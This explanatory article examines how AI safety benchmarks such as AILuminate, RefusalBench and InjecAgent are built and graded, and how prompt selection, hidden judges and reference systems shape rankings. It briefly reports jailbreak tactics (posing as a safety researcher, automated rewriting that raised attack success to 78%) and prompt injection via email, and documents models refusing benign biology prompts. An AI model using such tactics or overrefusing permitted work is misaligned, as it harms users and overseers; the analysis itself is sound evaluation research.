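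The prompts represent two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. "Naive" users ask directly for something harmful. "Knowledgeable" users try a simple trick, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher.

MLCommons didn't require suppliers to find prompts that particular models had failed, so AILuminate avoids the handicap that Humanity's Last Exam imposes on the models used to filter its questions. But suppliers could use language models to write prompts if they recorded doing so. A model might respond differently to prompts written by a closely related model, a risk included in the benchmark's own checklist of possible failures.

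Nobody knows how closely the commissioned prompts resemble what dangerous or vulnerable people type. Ghosh and colleagues consider using real prompts almost impossible because of users' privacy and the nature of the requests. Fifteen volunteers checked the realism of 30 to 50 prompts each, so they covered at most 750 prompts across four languages. The checklist includes three ways to bring the prompts closer to real use, including collecting them from deployed systems, and shows that MLCommons adopted none. Without data on real requests, nobody can reweight the results to reflect real use.

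### What hiding the prompts protects

MLCommons randomly divided the prompts into a practice set and an official set of 12,000 each. It originally published 10% of the practice set and supplied the rest on request, but now describes all the practice prompts as public. The official set stays secret, and developers receive a grade report without learning which prompts their system failed. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a system does much worse on the reserve prompts than on the older ones, its developer may have trained on the older ones.

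The random division could let data leak between the practice and hidden sets. MLCommons let suppliers write several variants of one original prompt, provided the variants weren't essentially the same. If a supplier wrote four variants and each had an even chance of going into either set, there is an 87.5% chance that both sets contain at least one. A developer who trained on the practice set could then do better on the hidden one without making its model safer in general. The near-copies in PDBbind cause the same problem in drug-binding tests. MLCommons could prevent this leak by keeping all variants of a prompt in one set, and it should be able to identify them because it required suppliers to submit the templates they used. The paper describes only a random draw and doesn't report how many prompts have a variant in the other set.

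The official prompts are also less secret than a test set that never leaves the tester's computers. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that online testing sends the prompts to the system being tested, which may run on its developer's servers. It warns that a developer who records them could unintentionally include them in later training data. MLCommons relies partly on rules to prevent misuse, and developers who break those rules, for example by tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's topics, risk a permanent ban.

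Before the official test, developers can have the same secret judges classify their model's responses to the practice prompts, and can see each result. A developer could therefore try many versions and submit the best, as on Chatbot Arena, but the official test uses new prompts, which removes any advantage that came from luck on the practice set. Even if a developer could publish the best of ten official runs, luck would lower the reported violation rate by only about half a percentage point on average, assuming equally good versions that violate the standard on 15% of independent prompts. However, a version that produces harmful responses the judges miss would keep that advantage on the official test.

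In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of such protections, including that MLCommons makes problems from unlimited testing 70% less likely by refusing to run official tests on demand. This figure is expert judgment rather than a measurement, and several of the experts, including McGregor, had also worked on AILuminate. The researchers still found significant risks in all 26 benchmarks they scored.

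### How the judges work

People can't easily read 12,000 responses from every system, so AILuminate uses a group of language models to classify each response as violating or acceptable. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further for this benchmark, and others are general models with special instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that one company's model will favour that company's chatbot.

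To train the judges, MLCommons collected responses from several AI systems to the practice prompts. Two contractors supplied human raters, and the majority vote of three raters decided the label for each response. The judges learn to imitate these labels, which serve as the reference answers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the raters needed clearer instructions and that more raters should have seen each response.

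MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, which meant flagging more acceptable responses. The paper plots how these errors affect grades, but its text gives no figure for either error rate. It describes the false-alarm rate as high, while the checklist in its appendix records that the judges reliably keep that rate low.

MLCommons keeps the judges secret so that developers can't build them into their chatbots and block every response the judges would flag. But this also prevents outsiders from measuring the judges' error rates or checking whether they vary between systems. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of model A's acceptable responses and 10% of model B's, perhaps because B discusses the dangerous topic while declining to help. If A truly violates the standard 8% of the time and B 5%, their measured rates are 9.8% and 14.5%, so A ranks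 as safer even though it commits more violations.

### Grades that depend on other models

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that the judges flag. To turn this into a grade, MLCommons divides it by the score of a *reference system*:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses flagged |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
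| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference system combines the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, so at least two accessible models always get Good or better.

The grades are therefore relative, except for Excellent. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* imply a reference rate of 24.4% for weapons and 11.1% for hate. A system flagged on 10% of the prompts in each category would be graded Very Good on weapons but only Good on hate. A system can be graded Very Good on weapons with up to 12.2% of its responses flagged, or 122 in 1,000, though some of these may be false alarms.

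The published results show how much the choice of reference system matters. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Google's Gemma 2 9B is Very Good in English. It is small and open enough to count as accessible, and the rule leaves room for only one accessible model with that grade. Gemma must therefore have been the better of the two reference models, with at most half the violation rate of the other. Suppose MLCommons had used the better score of the pair instead of the worse one. The grades would have changed as follows, with every response the same:

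| System | Published grade | Grade with Gemma as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Very Good | Good |
| The other reference model | Good | Fair or Poor |
| Ministral 8B (API) | Fair | Poor |
| Mistral Large (API) | Fair | Poor |
| OLMo 7B | Poor | Poor |

The two Mistral models must fall to Poor because their rates are at least 1.5 times the published reference rate. Gemma's rate is at most half the reference rate, so the Mistral models' rates are at least three times Gemma's.

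A weaker reference system has the opposite effect. MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a trial report for Chinese, implies a reference rate of about 59.7% for weapons. A system flagged on 25% of weapons prompts would be graded Good by the English cut-offs but Very Good by the Chinese ones. Even a system that gave a violating response to every Chinese weapons prompt would be graded Fair, because Poor would require a violation rate of about 179%. The same is true of nine of the twelve hazards in that report. The Chinese test uses different prompts, so this comparison illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that Chinese systems are graded more leniently overall.

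Changing the reference system can't reorder systems within one test, because MLCommons divides all their scores by the same number. But MLCommons intends the overall grade to help people without technical training decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. For that decision, a drop from Good to Fair can matter as much as a change in ranking. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference system to improve over time, so an unchanged chatbot could get a lower grade on a later version of the benchmark. Fixed cut-offs like the one for Excellent would avoid this, though somebody would have to decide how many violations are acceptable.

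### How judging errors affect the grades

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the judges' false alarms have much less effect on grades than on scores, because they also raise the reference system's score. They don't cancel out, however. Let v be a system's true violation rate, a the share of violations the judges miss, and b the share of acceptable responses they flag. The measured rate is

v(1 − a) + (1 − v)b

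Suppose the judges miss nothing but flag 10% of acceptable responses, and the reference system's true rate is 20%. Its measured rate is then 28%. Two other systems would get these grades:

| True rate | Correct grade | Measured rate | Ratio to the reference | Resulting grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Very Good | 15.4% | 0.55 | Good |
| 60% | Poor | 64% | 2.29 | Fair |

False alarms push every ratio towards 1, so each system looks closer to the reference in safety than it is. They also make the top grade unattainable. If the judges flagged just 1% of acceptable responses, even a perfectly safe system would have a measured rate ten times the limit for Excellent.

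Ghosh and colleagues think errors in judging were the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and they warn that a system's margin of error can span several grades. Variation from the choice of prompts should be smaller. With 12,000 independent prompts and a violation rate of 15%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.1 points. Both figures would be somewhat larger if some prompts were variants of others, because variants add less information than new prompts.

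A model can have a low violation rate without recognising danger. In a pilot study of questions about images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. AILuminate also doesn't penalise needless refusals. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could pass without producing any useful output, but considers such systems outliers.

### What changes with the language or the attack

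Of the 15 systems with published English grades, four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. None is Excellent. The French results that MLCommons published cover only three systems, but two of them also appear in the English list in the opposite order:

| System | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Very Good | Good |
| Mistral Large with output moderation | Good | Very Good |

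Both systems are graded against the same reference within each language, so the choice of reference can't explain the reversal. Mistral, a French company, may have made its system safer in French, or the judges may make different errors in the two languages. Either way, a buyer who relied on the English grades would have chosen the system that did worse in French.

The software around a model also affects its grade, as it did for coding agents. In English, Mistral Large was graded Fair through Mistral's ordinary service but Good with a moderation step that screens its output. Some companies' services include hidden safeguards, so the grades compare complete products and may be weak evidence about the underlying models.

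Each AILuminate test consists of one prompt and one response, so it doesn't measure how a system handles a user who rewrites a request after each refusal. PRISM Eval, a company that works with MLCommons, built a tool that automates this rewriting. In a preliminary analysis, the success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of changes. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. Adaptive attacks could therefore change the systems' ranking as well as their scores, and a fixed set of attack prompts could favour whichever system happens to resist the techniques it includes.

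MLCommons has since started a separate benchmark that measures how much a system's safety declines under attacks meant to get around its safeguards. By June 2026 this was still a draft, version 0.5, covering open-weight models whose names MLCommons withholds. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also describes work on a standard for AI agents. The main safety benchmark covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Its English results are for models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They don't carry over to newer models, because MLCommons counts a chatbot as a new system after any change that affects its workflow.

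Developers can still influence which results appear. MLCommons worked with them to choose one leading and one cheaper model from each, and let sponsors opt to be included. It lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results. Readers can therefore see that results are missing, whereas Arena's private tests leave no public record.

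A missing result can also affect other systems' grades. If Gemma had been left out of both the English results and the reference calculation, the third-best accessible model would have set the reference rate. That rate would have been the same or higher, and a higher rate makes good grades easier for the other systems to get.

### Suites run by governments

The UK government's AI Security Institute also helps maintain Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-to-run versions of published benchmarks, to which outside developers can contribute. Testing everyone's models with the same code removes some accidental differences between laboratories. But the contents depend on which published benchmarks contributors choose to adapt, and any wrong answers or leaked items in the originals carry over.

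Institutes that test models jointly can choose tasks and comparison models more deliberately. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, the US and UK institutes ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that they compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As with AILuminate, how capable o1 looked depended partly on this choice of models, but the institutes presented the comparison only as a measure of relative improvement, not as a grade. The international network of AI safety institutes began its own joint testing in 2024 with a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The pilot mainly let the institutes compare testing methods, and because it included only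 one model, it couldn't show whether different tasks would have changed a ranking.

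## How safety benchmarks choose their prompts

AILuminate's prompts cover twelve hazards that a working group listed in advance. Most builders of safety benchmarks start from a similar list. Some narrow the selection further, for example by keeping only prompts that people agree are harmful, or only those that certain models refuse. A benchmark containing only harmful prompts can hide large differences between models, and its mix of harms can reverse a ranking. The effects of the other choices are harder to measure.

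### Known risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by how well researchers already understood the risks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for risks their builders had defined beforehand, such as toxic language or stereotypes. Another 33 were built to find new forms of an expected risk. Five cover problems that are familiar elsewhere in machine learning but that safety researchers tend to overlook, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two can reveal behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

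The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. They define safety broadly, so the 210 include tests of bias and privacy. But modest sorting errors wouldn't change such a large imbalance.

Testing for known risks is reasonable, because nobody can write prompts for a danger they haven't thought of. The omission is most likely to mislead people who don't know about it, and only 72 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks were left out. Benchmarks also miss many risks that regulators and companies have already named. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, compared its detailed list of risks with three earlier benchmarks. The most comprehensive of these covered only 71% of the list.

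A ranking can be wrong if developers train their models to handle the same listed risks. Suppose model A answers 1% of harmful requests on the list and 20% of those off it, while model B answers 4% and 8%. A benchmark limited to the list ranks A as safer, but B is safer overall if more than a fifth of harmful requests fall outside the list. Yu and colleagues didn't compare models on listed and unlisted risks, so their review is good evidence of a gap in coverage, but not that the gap changes rankings.

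Builders also decide what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four well-known collections of prompts meant to expose unsafe behaviour. Harm was judged in HH-RLHF by which responses human raters preferred, in AdvBench by whether a response broke the model's own safety rules, and in HarmBench by a standard list of harms. The same response could therefore count as harmful in one collection and acceptable in another. The paper also reports 22 interviews with people who design or evaluate such collections, and concludes that the way these people think about risk leads them to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the particular user. This is consistent with the review by Yu and colleagues, in which 143 of the 210 benchmarks test only single exchanges.

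Most benchmarks also use a fixed set of prompts, so they can't cover harms that become common later. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and he was the only one who regularly updated his benchmark. The others said they didn't because of the cost or a lack of incentive, and one of them had never found out whether anyone was using his.

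### Prompts on which people agree

Safety researchers can leave out prompts if annotators disagree about whether a response would be harmful, just as ImageNet's builders left out images with a low selection frequency, but it is unclear how many do. Li and colleagues write that 94% of the benchmarks in the review disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and that builders often excluded borderline cases by requiring a minimum level of agreement.

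Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed (94%) acknowledge uncertainty of some kind, which can include uncertainty about which prompts the builders sampled or whether a model would give the same answer twice. Most of these acknowledgements are disclaimers. Yu and colleagues mention that some builders take votes among annotators or measure their agreement, but they don't report that any builders dropped the disputed items, so the 94% figure isn't evidence of how common dropping them is.

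The developers Li and colleagues interviewed had different views on what it means when annotators disagree. One thought a benchmark can't be valid unless its annotators label items consistently, and wanted the field to work harder on this. Another, who works on mental health, had organised group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. He noted that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful. A third pointed out that stereotypes vary around the world, and wanted benchmarks to record the full range of opinion instead of a single correct answer.

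Both positions have merit. Some disagreement comes from vague instructions or careless labelling, and keeping it adds noise to the scores. Other disagreement reflects real differences in values. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and more careful labelling wouldn't remove that difference. Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews, mostly arranged through their own contacts, so they can show that developers hold both views but not which is more common.

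The choice of prompts can determine how two models compare. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts on which all raters agree and 20 disputed ones, and that 60% of raters want a refusal on each disputed prompt. Both models handle the agreed prompts correctly, but model A refuses all the disputed prompts and model B answers them all.

| Treatment of the disputed prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
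| Drop them | 100% | 100% |
| Treat the majority view as correct | 100% | 83% |
| Give credit for the share of raters who approve | 93% | 90% |

Dropping the disputed prompts hides the only difference between the models, and taking the majority vote overstates how strongly people prefer A. If most of the 40% who want an answer belong to one group of users, that group may prefer B, and only the third method keeps the information needed to check.

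For *RefusalBench*, a test of biology prompts, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 control prompts that request clearly harmful help. Each had to be specific enough that knowledgeable reviewers would independently expect a refusal. They gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, so these prompts can't rank them. Three others each refused only once in 75 times, so prompts that nobody disputes can still identify very permissive models.

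### Questions that models refused

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong, which put the filter models at a disadvantage. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests, did the reverse. Five language models wrote 3,350 questions that violate Japan Medical Association guidelines, and five filter models from the same five model families responded to them. The researchers kept a question only if at least two filter models refused it, which they took as confirmation that it was harmful.

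This left 1,935 questions. Some of the 1,415 rejected questions may have been harmless, but others may have been harmful questions that most of the filter models answered. The benchmark can't measure how models handle those harmful questions, which may be where models most need to improve.

The filter should also favour the models used to build it. Suppose that the five filter models and one outside model each refuse half of the candidate questions, that their refusals are independent, and that each model always responds to a question in the same way. The chance that at least two of the five refuse a question, so that it survives the filter, is 81%. The chance that a question survives and a given filter model refuses it is 47%. Each filter model therefore refuses 0.47/0.81 ≈ 58% of the surviving questions, while the outside model still refuses 50%. If the models tend to refuse the same questions,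 the outside model's refusal rate also rises and the filter models' advantage shrinks.

Liu and colleagues checked for such an advantage in their final test, which expands the questions into 2,345 conversations. Other language models scored each response for safety from 1 to 10. The researchers compared 15 models from the five filter families with three from other families: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

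| Family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Families not used in the filter | 3 | 6.17 |

The 15 models scored about 1.1 points higher on average than the other three. The difference was highly significant when the researchers treated each of the 2,345 questions as a separate comparison (p < 0.001), but not significant when they treated each model as one observation (p = 0.30). They consider the second test more appropriate and conclude that the Claude and GPT models probably scored well because they are safer, not because of the filter.

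The second test is the better choice because more questions only make the scores of these 18 models more precise, without adding models from outside the filter families. But with only three outside models, the test had little chance of detecting an advantage. Pairing each of them with each of the other 15 models gives 45 pairs. The result would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if the outside models had scored higher in at most five pairs or, for a difference in the other direction, in at least 40.

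Liu and colleagues also estimated a 95% interval for the difference, from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are compatible with almost no difference and with a large one. For comparison, they report that Qwen3-8B lost 1.10 points after another developer trained it further on medical material. They acknowledge that the comparison has little statistical power and that they can't rule out that the filter had an effect.

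A larger sample of models would not fully solve the problem, because the families may differ in safety for reasons unrelated to the filter. The low scores of Gemini and DeepSeek don't rule out an advantage either, since those models might have scored lower without it. A more direct test would have doctors remove any harmless questions from both the 1,935 accepted questions and the 1,415 rejected ones, then give the same models the questions that remain. If the filter had no effect, the gap between the filter families and the others should be about the same in both groups of questions.

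Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing each model family's scores on conversations written by its own models with its scores on other conversations. They adjusted for each model's overall safety and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models did about equally well on both. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The researchers present this as evidence that models gain no advantage from familiar material. It also shows that the choice of which model writes the conversations can affect one family's scores more than others', in this case by lowering them.

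### Harmful prompts and harmless ones

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, because the benchmark doesn't test whether the model also refuses harmless ones. Similarly, scoring weather forecasts only on record-breaking days doesn't penalize false alarms.

Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and 1%. A scores higher on a test that contains only harmful prompts. Now suppose each model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. A answers one harmful request and refuses 990 harmless ones, while B answers five harmful requests and refuses 99 harmless ones. Choosing A prevents four harmful answers but adds 891 needless refusals. A is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 223 needless refusals. That may be true for requests about weapons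 but not for requests about mild insults.

Researchers have built separate tests of whether models wrongly refuse safe requests. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but resemble dangerous ones, like a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts. According to Weidener and colleagues, OR-Bench found that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A ranking based only on harmful prompts may therefore partly reward a general reluctance to answer.

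Researchers still use both tests, but the tests now reveal little about some models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an evaluation that uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and counts both outright and indirect refusals. It averages the refusal rates from the two tests, so each XSTest prompt counts about 4.5 times as much as an OR-Bench prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older tests of wrongful refusal are "close to saturated" for the six models it covers, meaning that the models' scores are so close to the best possible that the tests can barely separate them.

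Models can do well on those tests and still refuse legitimate requests in specialised fields. RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three, plus 15 control prompts. The three prompts in a set describe the same protein-design task and differ mainly in the protein involved. The prompt labelled "benign" concerns an ordinary human protein, the "borderline" one a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the "dual-use" one a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals is probably a response to the protein's apparent risk.

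The models that refused every control prompt differed widely here. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of the 141 prompts. A third of those are benign, so even if it refused all the rest, it must have refused at least roughly 84% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the study's largest gap between its refusal rates on dual-use and benign prompts, 78.7 percentage points, so it can't have refused more than about 21% of the benign prompts. On a small subset of benign prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%.

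The same gap was 65% smaller in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier versions, and 4.7 was no better at refusing dual-use prompts. All three versions refused every control prompt, so a test made only of clearly harmful prompts would have shown no change.

RefusalBench is strong evidence that refusal rates on harmful prompts can hide large differences in how models treat legitimate work. Its own ranking is more debatable because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose. A laboratory that studies toxins might prefer a model that answers these prompts. The results also describe services as much as models, because nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code and may have come from a filter around the model.

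Benchmark builders who add harmless prompts still have to choose which ones to include. XSTest and RefusalBench both measure wrongful refusal, but a model can do well on XSTest's questions with alarming words and badly on RefusalBench's routine biology. Builders who combine wrongful refusals and harmful answers into a single score also have to choose how much each counts, and users can't see that choice in the score. If builders report the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, users can apply their own weights.

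### How common each kind of request is

A benchmark with the same number of prompts in every harm category treats all the categories as equally common. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting the results with data on what people actually ask:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all user requests that fall in a category. If 1% of requests concern a certain harm and the model refuses 90% of those, it answers about 1 such request for every 1,000 requests of any kind.

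The researchers applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, and the prevalence comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The last two results printed in their main table don't follow from the formula, so the final column below is recalculated from the other two:

| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 1,000 | Answered per 1,000 requests |
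|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59.3 | 9.0 |

The paper's appendix lists the last two refusal rates the other way round, which would make the results 1.2 per 1,000 for violence and extremism and 11.5 for sexual content. With either set of rates, the model answers far more sexual requests than violent ones, although it refuses the two at similar rates.

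Yu and colleagues write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, because every model's result is multiplied by the same prevalence. It isn't always true of the total. The appendix gives these refusal rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta:

| Category | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 90.0% |
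| Hate and toxicity | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Violence and extremism | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Sexual content | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Average, with equal weights | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Average, weighted by prevalence | 71.1% | 80.2% |

Claude 3 Opus leads when the four categories count equally. When they are weighted by prevalence, it answers about 20.0 requests from these categories in every 1,000 requests it receives, while Llama 3 8B answers 13.7. The order reverses because sexual content, the only category in which Llama refuses more, makes up 86% of the requests in the four categories. In terms of the covariance identity, a benchmark that weights the categories equally gives too little weight to the requests on which Llama does better.

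Frequency alone is a poor measure of safety, though, because some harmful answers are much worse than others. Claude 3 Opus is ahead again if an answer in the other three categories counts as more than about 15 times as serious as one involving sexual content. Builders rarely provide such weights. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 have a principled reason for those levels.

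The prevalence figures are also uncertain. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat isn't a representative sample of users. Real requests may also be easier or harder to refuse than AIR 2024's prompts, most of which a language model wrote and people then reviewed. A hospital or school would need figures for its own users, because their requests may be very different from WildChat's.

Weighting results by the number of users, as well as by the type of request, gives an estimate of the total potential harm from each service. In a small trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from inadequate responses about suicide attempts was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5% of each model's responses fell below the standard. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and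 3% use Claude. A health authority could use that estimate to decide which service to examine first, but a parent choosing between the two would learn little from it about which one responds better.

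## Whether different safety benchmarks rank models alike

A test of 56 benchmarks found that safety benchmarks of the same concept, such as bias or refusal, often rank models differently, while benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge mostly rank them in nearly the same order. One possible reason is that builders of safety benchmarks choose different prompts, definitions of harm and scoring rules. Disagreement alone doesn't prove a selection effect, because two benchmarks labelled "bias" may measure different things. A selection effect is also possible when benchmarks agree, since they may all omit the same harms and so produce similarly wrong rankings.

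### What disagreement means for a buyer

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. InjecAgent tests whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, such as an email. The table shows five of the 18 models in their main comparison, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour:

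| Model | AgentHarm score | AgentHarm place | InjecAgent score | InjecAgent place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.32 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 2 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 4 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.35 | 5 | 0.34 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.3, and six of the ten pairs of models swap order. Across all 18 models, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.24.

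Of the five models, Llama 3.1 8B scored best on AgentHarm, but it obeyed the hidden instructions in 68% of its valid responses on InjecAgent. GPT-4.1 nano scored best on InjecAgent, but on average it completed more than half of each harmful task on AgentHarm. A regulator who required a score of at least 0.7 would approve three models using AgentHarm and two using InjecAgent, but only o3-mini would pass both.

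The two benchmarks can disagree without either being wrong, because they test different dangers, and Wang and colleagues didn't expect them to agree. A buyer whose agent reads email from strangers needs the InjecAgent result, while a company that offers an agent to the public also needs to know how it responds to harmful requests. Disagreement is more surprising between benchmarks that are meant to test the same thing.

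### How Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 model families. The paper counts 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks, but its tables suggest a split closer to 33 and 23, because 17 is the number of capability benchmarks left after the researchers dropped some.

The researchers grouped benchmarks by the purpose stated in each one's original paper. They used the categories of HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks, where these existed, and grouped the rest themselves. For example, they put both Aegis, described as a "content safety dataset", and the part of SG-Bench that tests "safety discrimination capabilities" under "safety detection". The other safety concepts are refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. The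 capability concepts are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation.

Some of these labels are very broad. "Unsafe behaviour" covers both WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both scores could be accurate.

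The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the best model's lead over the median model was less than 5% of the possible range. They dropped four more because scores depended on how the models formatted their answers. For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of models. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs with the same concept and pairs with different concepts. To estimate the margins of error, they resampled whole model families, because related models tend to get similar scores.

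They also checked individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. This check uses a simpler version of the formula that Sung and colleagues used to tell hard questions from flawed ones:

P(correct) = σ(β − θ)

As before, β is the model's ability and θ is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest twice, first giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, a single ability should predict the hidden answers about as well as separate abilities do.

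The researchers measured the quality of the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The gain in AUC from using separate abilities for the two benchmarks shows how much they differ in what they measure.

### Safety benchmarks agreed less than capability benchmarks

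Among benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, capability benchmarks correlated with one another more strongly than safety benchmarks did, by 0.29 on average. Many pairs of refusal, bias or safety-detection benchmarks had correlations close to zero or negative.

The difference was 0.21 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for the 26 released later, so old, weak models don't explain it. It barely changed when the researchers replaced the language model that judged many of the safety responses.

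Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Apart from summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed about as well as those with the same label, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks may largely measure the same general ability. The check of individual answers shows a similar pattern:

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
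| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two benchmarks of any one capability concept | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two benchmarks of any one safety concept | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this measure, refusal benchmarks agree only slightly less than reasoning benchmarks do. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks both show less disagreement than the safety average, so benchmarks of the other safety concepts must, on average, show more. Two refusal benchmarks may therefore be much closer substitutes than two bias benchmarks.

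The largest gain is for refusal paired with over-refusal, whose rankings had an average correlation of −0.42. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, as OR-Bench had found. The relationship was weaker among newer models (−0.30) than older ones (−0.51), so developers may have become better at avoiding this trade-off.

### Benchmarks with the same format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they ask for answers in the same way. They tried to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared an answer format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses compared with a fixed answer, and free responses judged by another language model. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138).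 When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because all but one of the refusal benchmarks in this group use a language-model judge and none of the other benchmarks do. It is therefore hard to tell from the regression whether the refusal benchmarks agree because they share a judge or because they all test refusal.

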